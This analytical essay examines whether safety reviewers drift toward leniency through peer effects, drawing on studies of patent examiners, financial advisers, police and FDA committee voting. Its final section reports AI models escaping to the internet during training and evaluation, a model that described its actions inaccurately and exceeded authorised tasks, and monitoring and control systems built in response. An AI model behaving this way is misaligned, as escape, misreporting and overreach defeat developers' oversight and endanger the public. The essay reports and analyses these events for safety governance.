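In 1993 Manski showed that a difficulty remains even if researchers can rule out common causes and like-minded people choosing each other. He called it the reflection problem, because a person and their mirror image move together and an observer who didn't know how mirrors work couldn't tell which one was leading. Suppose that a reviewer's strictness depends on her own training and on how strict her team is:

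strictness = own training + ½ × (team's average strictness)

Averaging this over the team shows that the team's average strictness is twice its average training. Substituting that back in gives

strictness = own training + team's average training

But the second formula would also hold if reviewers ignored one another's strictness and just benefited from having well-trained colleagues. No amount of data on settled teams can distinguish the two cases. If a reviewer relaxes for private reasons, her colleagues will relax too if they respond to her strictness, but not if they respond only to her training, which hasn't changed.

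To isolate the influence of colleagues, researchers look for an event that changes a person's colleagues for reasons unrelated to her own conduct. If a lottery assigns people to teams, like-minded people can't choose each other. Researchers can then measure how the new colleagues behaved before they met her, when she couldn't have influenced them. They can also compare her with others at the same employer who met different newcomers, which removes the effect of anything that happened across the whole employer. Lotteries are rare at work, so most studies use mergers, transfers or ordinary staff turnover.

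### Patent examiners

Patent examination is the closest to safety review of the professions researchers have studied in this way. An examiner decides whether an invention meets a written legal standard that leaves much to judgement. Examiners at the US Patent Office work in units of eight to fifteen people who specialise in one technical field, but each examines applications largely alone.

Wasserman and Frakes (2021), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Peer Effects, and Telecommuting*, scored each patent examiner's colleagues by the share of applications they grant over their whole careers. A unit's average therefore changes when people join or leave, but hardly at all when everyone in it has a lenient year. They tracked how each examiner's grant rate changed as her colleagues changed, adjusting for differences between units and between years. When her colleagues' grant rate was one standard deviation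 higher, an examiner in her first two years raised her own by 0.15 standard deviations.

According to a summary of the study by Xu, Yan and Zheng (2024), the data cover more than a million applications from 2001 to 2012, of which examiners granted about 70%. When colleagues' average grant rate is ten percentage points higher, a new examiner's own rate rises by about four points. From her third year, it rises by only about two and a half points.

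From 2006 the Patent Office let experienced examiners work from home at least four days a week. Wasserman and Frakes found that when examiners worked from home, they influenced their colleagues less and were influenced less by them. An instruction from headquarters would have reached examiners at home too, so a common cause of that kind can't easily explain the difference. The teleworkers were not a random group, since they needed two years' service and good ratings. But senior colleagues generally had more influence than junior ones, so seniority alone should have made the teleworkers more influential.

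Another check compares two grounds for refusing a patent. An invention lacks novelty if a single earlier document already contains all of it. It is obvious if a skilled person could have arrived at it by combining several earlier documents. Judging obviousness is much more a matter of opinion. Colleagues affected how often an examiner refused applications as obvious, but there was little sign that they affected refusals for lack of novelty. If changes in a unit's membership had merely coincided with better or worse applications, the rates of both kinds of refusal should have changed.

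Wasserman and Frakes think that patent examiners influence one another partly by passing on knowledge rather than through peer pressure. Examiners were slightly more likely to cite the favourite patents of colleagues who worked in the office than those of colleagues who worked from home. Colleagues also seem to have mattered more than supervisors, even though supervisors had more power to reward or punish. The influence lasted for some time after the colleagues had left, which suggests that examiners had learned a habit, though people can also internalise pressure.

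Learning may improve an examiner's decisions, so a changed grant rate alone can't show whether her standard has moved. The study shows that peers affect examiners' decisions, but it doesn't establish drift.

### New colleagues with a bad record

Dimmock and colleagues studied 483 mergers between American financial advisory firms from 1999 to 2011. In their illustration, two firms merge and combine their branches in Boston and Chicago. The buyer's Boston advisers have a history of fraud, while its Chicago advisers have none. The other firm's advisers in both cities share an employer before and after the merger, but only those in Boston now work with people who have a record of fraud. The question is whether the Boston group then commits more fraud than the Chicago group.

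An adviser was 38% more likely to commit fraud in the three years after the merger if an above-average share of his new co-workers had done so before it. Only 1.8% of advisers committed fraud in those three years, so the increase amounts to roughly seven more offenders per 1,000. In *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, their summary of the version published in 2018, Dimmock and Gerken give a similar figure of 37% for a narrower definition of misconduct. They also estimate that each case leads to another 0.59 cases through co-workers.

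The 2015 draft gives evidence against two other explanations, lax supervisors and bad branch rules. Leaving supervisors out barely changed the result, and a new supervisor with a record had no significant effect. The buyer's rules usually survive a merger, so if rules were the cause, the buyer's own advisers should have been less affected by their new colleagues, but they were not. In 5,000 simulations that assigned advisers at random to branches of their firm, the largest effect was less than half the real one.

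The records show substantiated complaints rather than conduct, which leaves one doubt. If a branch's reputation makes customers quicker to complain about everyone who works there, some of the apparent spread would come from better detection.

The same doubt applies to research on police misconduct. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes work by Quispe-Torreblanca and Stewart, who followed about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police from 2011 to 2014. They used the changes in a group's misconduct record that occur when officers move between groups. When group members' earlier misconduct was 10% higher, an officer's own later misconduct was about 8% higher. Ojmarrh Mitchell, a criminologist who wrote a commentary on the study, told PBS that the results "indicate a causal relationship". They are better evidence than a resemblance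 between colleagues, but police forces seldom move officers at random, and a unit with a poor record may receive officers who are already more likely to commit misconduct.

In *Is Police Misconduct Contagious?*, Simpson and Kirk (2022) found no such spread in Dallas. They used records of more than 1.1 million emergency calls to work out which of 3,475 officers had attended incidents together in 2013 and 2014, then tested whether officers who had worked directly with colleagues who had misbehaved were more likely to misbehave themselves. Both studies could be right. Officers may pick up habits from the group they belong to rather than from whoever answers the same call, or two years may be too short to see an effect on something as rare as recorded misconduct. Even so, a peer effect found in one police force can't be assumed in another.

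Of the police studies, *Network Effects in Police Use of Force* (Ba, Holz and Rivera, 2019) has the cleanest random assignment. A lottery decided which Chicago recruits attended the police academy together, so they can't have ended up in the same class because they were alike. When an officer was later injured on duty, former classmates used substantially more force in the following week and injured more civilians, but injuries to officers did not fall significantly. The classmates were reacting to a colleague's injury rather than copying a colleague's judgement, so the study shows that professional ties affect conduct, but not that standards spread through them.

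### A famous experiment that can bear little weight

Laboratory experiments are useful for this question because researchers can control who meets whom. In the best-known experiment on the spread of rule-breaking, Francesca Gino, Shahar Ayal and Dan Ariely (2009) paid students at Carnegie Mellon University to solve number puzzles and let them report their own scores. An actor posing as a participant announced after an impossibly short time that he had solved everything, and left with the full reward. Cheating rose when he seemed to be a fellow student but fell when he wore a T-shirt from the University of Pittsburgh, a local rival. Cheating also fell in a second experiment, in which he only asked a question that drew attention to the possibility of cheating.

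The result is plausible and has some support from the adviser study, where influence appeared stronger between people of similar age or the same ethnicity. But confidence in the experiment itself should be low. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after concluding that she had committed research misconduct. She denies this, and the 2009 paper was not one of those that led to Harvard's decision. In 2021 a journal retracted a different paper that she and Ariely had written with others, because the data Ariely had supplied for one experiment were fabricated. He denies fabricating them.

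In 2018 a large group of laboratories used the same kind of puzzle to repeat another of Ariely's experiments, in which moral reminders had reduced cheating, and did not find the effect. This is a further reason for caution about the T-shirt experiment, although it tested a different claim. There appears to be no large independent replication of the T-shirt experiment itself. The case for peer effects among professionals is just as strong without that experiment.

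### Can strict colleagues raise a standard?

Wasserman and Frakes's patent study gives a single estimate for the influence of stricter and more lenient colleagues. By that estimate, joining stricter colleagues should lower an examiner's grant rate about as much as joining lenient ones would raise it. The estimate doesn't show that the two effects are equally strong, but it would be odd if examiners learned only from lenient colleagues.

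Dimmock and Gerken believe that bad behaviour is easier to learn than good. They write that honest employees rarely persuade dishonest ones to make better choices, but their summary gives no figures for this comparison. The difference is plausible for fraud, because a dishonest adviser can teach colleagues a profitable trick, while all an honest one can teach is mostly restraint.

Other evidence suggests that good conduct can spread, depending on its source. *Financial fraud contagion through board interlocks* examined companies listed in China from 2005 to 2014 that were linked through their boards. Honest conduct by lower-status partners made a company less likely to commit fraud, but honest conduct by higher-status partners had no effect. Fraud spread only from higher-status partners. The study is about firms rather than individuals, and the links between them are not random. If something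 similar happens in a safety team, a senior reviewer who relaxes her standards would do more harm than a junior one, and a strict junior reviewer might do more good than her rank suggests.

However, new colleagues may not be the cause when misconduct falls after they arrive. Yimfor and Tookes point out in *Misconduct Synergies from Mergers* that a merger can improve monitoring and discipline across the combined firm, which would be a common cause rather than a peer effect.

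If strict and lenient reviewers influence each other equally, moving them between teams brings the teams' standards closer together and leaves the company's average about where it was. If leniency spreads more easily than strictness, the same moves lower the average, even without new hires or rule changes.

### How far the findings carry over

The misconduct studies are the least applicable to safety review. An adviser who trades a client's shares just to earn commission knows he is breaking a rule, and a new colleague may show him how to do it or convince him that nobody gets caught. A safety reviewer whose standard has slipped usually thinks she is still applying the rule. The adviser study is good evidence that co-workers can influence conduct separately from managers and company-wide incentives, but its 37% figure can't be used to estimate how much more often a reviewer would approve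 a risky AI model.

The patent findings are more relevant, mainly because colleagues influenced judgements of obviousness more than judgements of novelty. Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk is as open to interpretation as whether an invention is obvious, while checking whether a model scored above a fixed number on a test is closer to judging novelty. Peer effects in safety review are therefore more likely when reviewers judge safeguards or borderline results than when they read clear scores.

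The size of the effect is harder to generalize from patent examiners to safety reviewers. Patent examiners decide many routine applications, and after two years they can rely on their own experience. Safety reviewers decide a few large cases, each partly new, so even a veteran may look to colleagues for guidance as a new examiner does. But a major release gets far more attention than a patent application, and reviewers have strong reasons to form their own view of it. They also work as a group and deliberately share evidence, which makes them more like drug advisory committees, where herding is a known concern. Safety reviewers therefore probably influence each other more than patent examiners do, but some of that influence will be the exchange of information that a panel exists for.

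If the patent figures did apply, one reviewer's leniency would spread to colleagues, but their combined change would be smaller than the original one. If a team of ten replaced one reviewer with somebody who approves 30 percentage points more often, the average approval rate among each remaining reviewer's colleagues would rise by about three points. Each of the nine would then approve between 0.9 and 1.4 points more often. Together, these increases would equal between a quarter and a little over two-fifths of the newcomer's 30 points. On these figures, as in the averaging models, a large and lasting fall in the standard would need another cause.

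Such an effect would also be nearly impossible to detect in a developer's approval rate. Wasserman and Frakes could measure a change of a few points because the Patent Office had made over a million decisions. To detect a rise in approvals from 70% to 74% fairly reliably, a developer would need about 2,000 decisions before the change and 2,000 after it, which is far more models than any developer reviews.

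## Threshold or cascade: which model describes reviewers better?

Patent examiners and financial advisers respond to their colleagues, but the studies of them don't establish why. A safety reviewer might relax her standard because enough colleagues have relaxed theirs, as in a threshold model, or because their approvals persuade her that an AI model is safe, as in an information cascade. The difference matters to a company that wants to protect its standard, because hiding early votes should prevent a cascade, but a reviewer who is afraid to object alone mainly needs a colleague who will object too.

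### What each account predicts

The table adds two rival explanations, normalization of deviance and a common cause such as a deadline. It applies to a panel that has recently become more lenient.

| Account | Votes become simultaneous | One strict member leaves | New public evidence of danger appears | Someone asks reviewers in private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold effect | Agreement falls, but may recover if colleagues see the votes afterwards | Often nothing, but sometimes most of the team relaxes | Little change, unless several reviewers become strict together | Some are stricter than they are in front of colleagues |
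| Information cascade | Agreement falls and stays lower | Little change, unless she usually voted early | Approvals may stop, even if the evidence is modest | They give the same verdict, but their own evidence often points the other way |
| Normalization of deviance | Little change | Little change, because the precedents stay on file | Reviewers compare it with what they have already accepted, and often carry on | They give the same verdict and cite earlier approvals |
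| Common cause | Little change | Little change beyond her own vote | Everyone becomes somewhat stricter, but the pressure remains | They are stricter if their answer can't delay a launch |

Simultaneous voting can show whether visible votes affect reviewers, but it can't by itself separate a threshold effect from a cascade, since in both a reviewer reacts to votes she can see. Private questioning is more informative, though a reviewer who copies others to protect her reputation would also answer differently in private from how she voted.

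### The FDA changes how its committees vote

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts on its most difficult drug and device applications. Members read the evidence beforehand, question the manufacturer and FDA staff, debate for about a day, and then vote on questions such as whether a drug is safe. The FDA usually follows their advice. Until 2007, members generally voted aloud, one after another, often giving their reasons as they went. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the member the chairman called on first replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

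From August 2007, the FDA had advisory committee members vote at the same time and explain their votes only after the count. *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) traces the change to heavy criticism. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx in 2004, and in February 2005 a committee voted 17 to 15 for letting it back on the market. The New York Times then found that 10 of the 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. The FDA said it adopted the new procedure because of the risk of "momentum", in which early votes sway later ones, and its guidance cited Banerjee's work on herding.

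*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study in the journal Management Science, covers 1,091 questions from 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. It reports that the share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjustment for product type, question wording and committee make-up, the estimated fall is smaller, from 44.5% to 32.1%.

The before-and-after comparison has no control group, because all committees were meant to switch to the new procedure. The FDA also tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time, which could have changed who sat on the committees. The result holds after adjusting for members' financial conflicts, and also when the comparison is limited to three years either side of the change. A common cause may have happened to weaken in 2007, but the change in procedure is the more likely explanation.

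### How to find herding in a list of votes

Committee members may vote unanimously because the case is easy or because they imitate each other. To distinguish these explanations, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) uses a structural model, which is a set of equations for how people decide. It estimates the unknown quantities in those equations by finding the values that make the actual votes most likely. The data are 10,466 votes on 813 questions about drugs from 1996 to 2014.

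In their model, every question has a correct answer that nobody knows. Members share a starting belief about the drug, and each also forms a private impression, a number roughly between 0 and 1 that tends to be higher when "yes" is correct. A member votes yes if her confidence in that answer reaches the level she requires, which is her standard of proof. Some members rely only on their own impressions, while others also update their beliefs after each vote they hear.

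The 2007 change makes it possible to estimate these quantities separately. When members vote at the same time, they cannot copy one another's votes, so agreement reflects the quality of the drug and the accuracy of members' impressions. A member who rarely votes yes, whatever the drug, probably has a high standard of proof. Once those quantities are estimated, the order of the sequential votes shows how much members followed one another. If they did not follow one another, a yes should be no more likely after a run of yeses than the drug's quality would suggest.

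Newham and Midjord estimate that a member's impression points the wrong way about 20% of the time and that she votes yes once she is 58% sure. About half of the members take account of earlier votes. Suppose the committee starts at even odds. Someone who ignores her colleagues votes yes if her impression is above

½ + (π − μ) / [2τ(π + μ − 2πμ)]

where μ is her belief before she consults her own impression, π is her standard of proof and τ is the accuracy of her impression. With μ at 0.5, π at 0.58 and τ at the estimated 1.26, this cut-off is 0.56. If the first member votes yes, a second member who takes account of it raises μ to about 0.84, and her cut-off falls to 0.27. She will now vote yes with an impression of 0.4, which would otherwise have led her to vote no. Her standard of proof is still 58%, so the change is in her belief about the drug.

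Newham and Midjord call this a herd vote, and they count such votes by simulating the same members under both procedures. Around half of the panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment, but only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, because panelists' assessments usually agreed with the earlier votes. Those herd votes still made committees look much more united. In the simulations, they raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25% when the odds started even, and from about 29% to 43% when the drug looked promising from the start.

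These estimates support a weaker kind of cascade than the textbook one. If half of the members keep voting on their own evidence, their votes still add information, and a run of approvals can still end. Temporary members were more likely to follow others, at 55% compared with 38% for regular members. A company that rotates its reviewers to get fresh judgement could therefore lose some of the benefit if newcomers hear the veterans' verdicts first.

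The estimates can't rule out a threshold effect, because the model assumes that members follow votes in order to learn from them. If a member went along with the majority to avoid standing alone, the model would count that as learning. At least one vote in the transcripts fits that motive better. In 2003 a member said that everyone's answer should really be no, and then voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". In 2005 another changed his no to a yes after hearing colleagues attach the same reservation to their yes votes. He seems to have learned how they understood the question rather than anything about the drug. Urfalino and Costa, who collected both cases, point out that nobody can detect when a member silently changes her mind before her turn.

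### What members did once they couldn't wait for the votes

Simultaneous voting also changed the debate before the vote. The Management Science study represented every word in a transcript as a point in a space where words of similar meaning lie close together, and measured how widely the points were spread. The spread increased after 2007, which suggests that committees covered more varied subjects. Members also directed more of their questions at one another (9.9%, up from 8.0%) and shared the speaking time more equally. The proposed reason is that members who vote simultaneously can't learn their colleagues' opinions by hearing their votes first, so they have to ask.

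The study estimates that this broader discussion explains about half of the fall in unanimity. The remaining fall is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that direct imitation was unimportant. The result does suggest caution about attributing the whole fall to herding on votes. *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (2024), another structural study of FDA committees, also found that deliberation makes their decisions considerably more accurate, and that changing the rules of debate or the membership does not always help.

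Decisions may have improved too. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, the share that manufacturers later withdrew or discontinued over safety or efficacy fell from 6 of 70 under the old procedure to 5 of 145 under the new one. Among those that entered the market without the FDA's most serious warning label, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Problems with the newer drugs have had less time to emerge. After adjustment for this difference, there were still fewer new warnings, but no statistically clear fall in withdrawals.

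The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, a difference that chance could easily produce. In Newham and Midjord's data, the share of yes votes fell slightly, from 66% to 61%. So colleagues can influence one another's votes a good deal without moving the standard in any consistent direction, which means that herding alone is not enough to show drift.

### Late speakers who disagree

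In a simple cascade, dissent should come early, before the run of agreement begins. David Broniatowski and Christopher Magee found the reverse in *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, which examines the FDA panel on heart and circulatory devices from 1997 to 2005. Members who spoke later in the discussion were more often in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. When the panel voted in turn, members who voted later were also more often in the minority, but this effect was weaker.

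The study left out unanimous votes, where any complete cascades would appear. Even in the remaining votes, a simple cascade would put the dissenters near the start. One possible explanation is that an early speaker wins over some of her colleagues and so ends up in the majority, whereas someone who speaks last has few people left to persuade. Members would then be influencing each other through their arguments, and simultaneous voting would not remove that influence. In MIT News' *New paper examines how seating of FDA advisory committee members might impact*, Broniatowski commented that someone has to speak first and "will likely exert some degree of influence". The seating plan could also have placed unusual members at the end. Newham and Midjord found no link between voting order and members' recorded characteristics on the drug committees, but the same may not be true of a device panel.

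The device panels also make the date of the reform less certain. This panel was already holding some simultaneous votes before 2007, while FDAnews' *‘Blind’ PMA Panels More Likely to Give Thumbs Up, Analysis Finds* (2018) dates the switch for device panels to 2010. It reports that panelists then found it easier to vote yes, although the FDA had also changed the wording of the question. Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* describes an uneven start for drug panels too. The Management Science study pools drugs and devices and dates the change for both to August 2007. If it misclassified some meetings as before or after the change, it probably understated the effect.

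### Votes that add little

Wikipedia's editors elect administrators by public votes that last about a week, and most voters give a short reason. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) scored 198,275 of these votes from 2003 to 2013 on how much each reason added. A vote that cites particular edits scores high, while "Support, per above" scores low. Later voters cited less evidence and deferred more, even when the study compared the same person's votes in different elections.

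Neither model explains this well. If voters were responding to the number of earlier supporters, they should have deferred most when the count was most lopsided, but the decline in substance was steeper in close elections. The volume of text already on the page predicted the decline. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for that volume, a voter's place in the order made almost no difference, and earlier evidence had more effect than earlier expressions of agreement. Many late voters may have read the case, found that others had already made their point, and signed.

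That is often sensible, and candidates who won with thin support of this kind were no more likely to be removed for misconduct later. The measures of success were mostly activity and length of service, so they could miss poor judgement. The text also can't show whether a voter checked the evidence before agreeing with it. Still, eighty signatures may represent only a handful of independent assessments. This could mislead a safety team even if the decision was right, because the executive who reads the file or the reviewer of the next model may take unanimity as a sign of thorough checking.

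### An experiment with copiers

*Phase transition to two-peaks phase in an information cascade voting experiment* (Mori, Hisakado and Takahashi, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment in which Japanese students answered two-choice quiz questions, first alone and then after seeing how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. The researchers used the answers given alone to estimate what share of the group was guessing and so had reason to copy.

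In the larger experiment, with about 50 people in each sequence, the majority ended up wrong in 0 of 33 cases when about 42% of people were guessing, 9 of 46 when 79% were, and 16 of 43 when 97% were. So a minority who know the answer can usually keep the majority from being wrong, but this protection is already weaker when they make up about a fifth of the group.

The copying rule looks like a threshold process. For someone who was guessing, the estimated chance of choosing an option was

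½ [1 + 0.761 × tanh(3.8 × (x − ½))]

where x is the share of earlier participants who had chosen it and tanh is a function that traces an S-shaped curve. At 60% support the chance is 64%, at 75% it is 78%, and at 100% it is still only 86%. If everyone were guessing, the curve would have a tipping point at an even split, and the group would settle with about 82% on one answer, right or wrong. Adding about 7% who know the answer removes the wrong resting place. This is why the simulations of up to a million people showed a critical share of copiers of 93.4%, above which a wrong majority can last indefinitely.

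These students had little reason to fear standing out, because they answered behind partitions or in front of an experimenter, and Mori and colleagues rewarded them for correct answers. An S-shaped response to colleagues can therefore arise from people trying to be right, so it doesn't prove social pressure. The critical share means little for a panel of ten, and safety reviewers usually know more about what they are judging than someone guessing at a quiz.

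### Where each model fits a safety review

The chain of approvals at an AI developer most resembles a cascade, because later reviewers may see the earlier conclusion more clearly than the doubts behind it. Evidence from the drug committees suggests that some but not all of these reviewers will defer, and that newcomers will defer most.

Threshold effects are more likely in decisions about how to behave among colleagues, such as whether to ask for another week of testing or object to a launch that everyone else supports. The FDA studies provide little evidence about these decisions because their subjects were outside experts who met for a day and did not work for the agency. The Management Science study warns that members of permanent committees inside an organisation have continuing relationships to protect and may face worse consequences for disagreeing. The best evidence for deference therefore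 comes from a setting where social pressure was probably weaker than it is at a company.

A combination of the threshold and cascade models could produce a standard that keeps falling, if reviewers approve work partly out of deference and those approvals later serve as precedents. Neither model produces this alone, because a cascade concerns one decision and a threshold process stops when no other reviewer is ready to relax.

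Suppose each of three reviewers, on her own evidence, would approve a borderline model 30% of the time. If they vote at the same time, all three approve it in about 3% of cases. If they vote in turn, and the second and third each copy the first half of the time, unanimous approval rises to about 13%. Unanimous refusal also rises, from 34% to 51%, so deference alone doesn't favour leniency. But a team has more reason to reopen a refusal than an approval. The approval stays on file with three signatures and no record of doubt, and the next panel may use it as the standard for a slightly riskier model, much as NASA relied on earlier approvals in its O-ring reviews. Once a few reviewers rely on the precedent, a colleague who still applies the old rule has to explain why she disagrees with them.

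The hybrid makes the distinct prediction that reviewers will be more lenient with a model that resembles one approved unanimously than with an equally risky model that resembles one approved on a split vote, even if the same number of people had real confidence in each of the earlier models. None of the studies described here tests this, so the hybrid remains a conjecture, though its parts have separate support.

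### The data that would decide it

A company could find out by recording three judgements from each reviewer: one before hearing from anyone, one after reading colleagues' reasons but not their verdicts, and the final vote. It would also need to log which verdicts the reviewer had seen before voting and which earlier approvals she cited. A change after reading the reasons may be legitimate persuasion. A further change after seeing the verdicts would be a herd vote, which the company could observe directly without a structural model. With 400 recorded votes, a true herd-vote rate of 9% would usually be measured at between 6% and 12%. No developer releases that many models, but one that requires approval for individual research jobs, as OpenAI reportedly does, might collect the votes fairly quickly.

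To learn why reviewers follow their colleagues, the company could vary what they see. It could show all reviewers the same test result and tell only some of them, truthfully, that three colleagues had approved the job based on that result alone. The approvals add almost no information, so a reviewer who follows colleagues only to learn from them should treat the two cases alike. If the approvals still make her more lenient, she is responding to the number of colleagues who approved. The company could also hide some final votes from colleagues. This should weaken a threshold effect that comes from fear of isolation, but a cascade should persist as long as reviewers can still see the earlier votes.

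## What the public record of AI developers shows

No AI developer has published its reviewers' individual votes, so outsiders have to judge from a company's decisions whether its standard has slipped. They can compare what a rule required with what the company did and how it explained itself. Several release decisions since 2024 look more lenient than the rules allowed. In the second half of 2026, however, OpenAI twice stopped training its most advanced models and held back a model it had planned to release.

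### Releases under a deadline

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Its rules at the time barred the release of any model above "medium" risk, so staff had to test the model to know whether they could launch it. Three employees told the Washington Post anonymously that OpenAI had rushed the tests to meet the launch date. Ayag's summary of the Post's report for the news site Rappler quotes one of them as saying that OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged the strain on staff.

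The employees complained that they had too little time to find a dangerous result, not that anyone had ignored one. Rushed tests can let unsafe models through even if the standard doesn't change. If the hypothetical panel that blocks 90% of unsafe models kept its cut-off, but hurried testing reduced its sensitivity from 2.1 to 1.5, it would block 83% of unsafe models and 30% of safe ones, up from 20%. The GPT-4o case is therefore evidence of commercial pressure, but it isn't clear evidence of drift.

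Two years later, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a republished New York Times report, says they sent the emails some months before the Hugging Face incident. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI now says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

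OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach the Critical capability threshold. OpenAI had not yet classed any model as Critical, so the two employees may have been asking for more than the rule required. After retrospective testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation. If so, it had protected ordinary use better than its tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity through monitoring it built afterwards. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the system alerted staff more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had reached Hugging Face. An attack is easier to detect when engineers already know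 how it went, but the replay suggests that the two employees were worried about the right thing.

The emails are the best public evidence that commercial pressure has affected safety decisions at a leading developer, because the executives named the release date themselves. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because employees at a large company raise many concerns and journalists look for the ones that came before a disaster. The emails also do not show a peer effect. Other staff may have concluded from the reply that objecting was pointless, which would lower their personal thresholds, but nobody has reported that.

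### Rules that turned out not to apply

In three other cases, a company argued that its rule did not cover the model. xAI's rule was the clearest. The framework it published in August 2025 barred it from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher recounts that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Gallagher objects that losing control of a model may be a greater risk when it acts as an agent. The framework also contained no such exemption, which is odd because xAI had finished it only a week earlier.

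This can't be the slow process Vaughan described, because no series of harmless breaches came before it. Either xAI never meant the limit to be general, or it set the limit aside the first time it was inconvenient. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. One such score proves little, but a series of them would suggest that developers were trying to meet the limit rather than to make their models honest.

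In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under its Preparedness Framework, that rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which means a model acting against the intentions of its developers or users. OpenAI wrote at the start of the system card that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to test for. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

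Whichever reading of the text is correct, OpenAI's reading shifted the burden of proof. The company could not measure an ability, treated it as absent, and released GPT-5.3-Codex. That release is closer to a documented case of this reversal than anything Barkett and colleagues present.

On the accepted-exceptions view, this reading should then have become a precedent, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that the framework requires safeguards even for internal use, given the model's cyber capabilities "and ability to act autonomously". OpenAI still seems to treat autonomy as part of the trigger, but this time it imposed the safeguards and paused work that did not comply.

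Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released an upgrade to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model spends longer on a problem. The upgraded Deep Think scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had done further evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the launch, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro before Google announced it.

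The inference is plausible but unconfirmed. OpenAI, like Google, treats a slower and more powerful mode as covered by tests on the basic model. In *GPT 5.5*, from his newsletter thezvi, Mowshowitz accepts this in most cases, because GPT-5.5-Pro is the same underlying model with far more computing power. But a score that more than doubles is surely a material increase in performance, whatever produced it. Google's first answer therefore didn't satisfy the company's own rule. Its second answer might have, if staff ran the extra evaluations before the launch.

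According to Google's first account, its staff applied an approval for one system to a more capable one. This would be expected if exceptions had become accepted. A mistake made in an information cascade could also persist in this way after the decision that produced it.

All three companies read their rules in a way that allowed a release. These cases are a selective sample, because the Midas Project looks for them and nobody lists the times staff read a rule strictly and delayed a launch. Two of the decisions fell in February 2026, the month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Shared commercial pressure could explain the timing, as could companies watching one another. The timing could also be a coincidence, since each company had probably been preparing its decision before it could see what the others would do.

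### Decisions that cost OpenAI time

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet. It later restored code execution with tighter restrictions and assessed each job before letting it resume. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter requirements caused significant costs and delays.

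OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a model in training used a network misconfiguration to reach the internet on 20 September. The pause lasted 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*), and was the second in three months, according to The Insider (*OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet by the time training resumed on 1 October.

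The framework's rule on halting development concerns capability levels rather than escapes, so the September pause seems to go beyond what it required. Under Barkett and colleagues' test, both pauses count as learning because each followed new information about safety. However, both followed an escape, and a strict response to a visible failure doesn't show that the standard was sound before the failure. The August measures are somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI adopted them partly on a preliminary finding about Astra's abilities, before that model was released.

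OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it because of how it behaved in tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the tests found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor. The model sometimes described its own actions inaccurately, and it tended to exceed the tasks it was authorised to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". Staff rejected the release after judging the model's conduct by a standard that has no published number; the capability thresholds did not force the decision.

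Jain's explanation counts against the idea that reviewers at OpenAI had stopped saying no. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if a refusal were more expensive. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it lost a launch rather than the whole investment. Approving the model would also have carried risks for OpenAI, because a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop the company from deploying new models without outside safety checks.

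OpenAI has also openly tightened its procedure. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees start to use it. When OpenAI began requiring an approved safety case for every research job with an agent, it also introduced a way to enforce the rule. Raj explains that each job needs permission from a central system called Control Room whenever it requests output from a model, and the system refuses if staff or a monitor has stopped the job.

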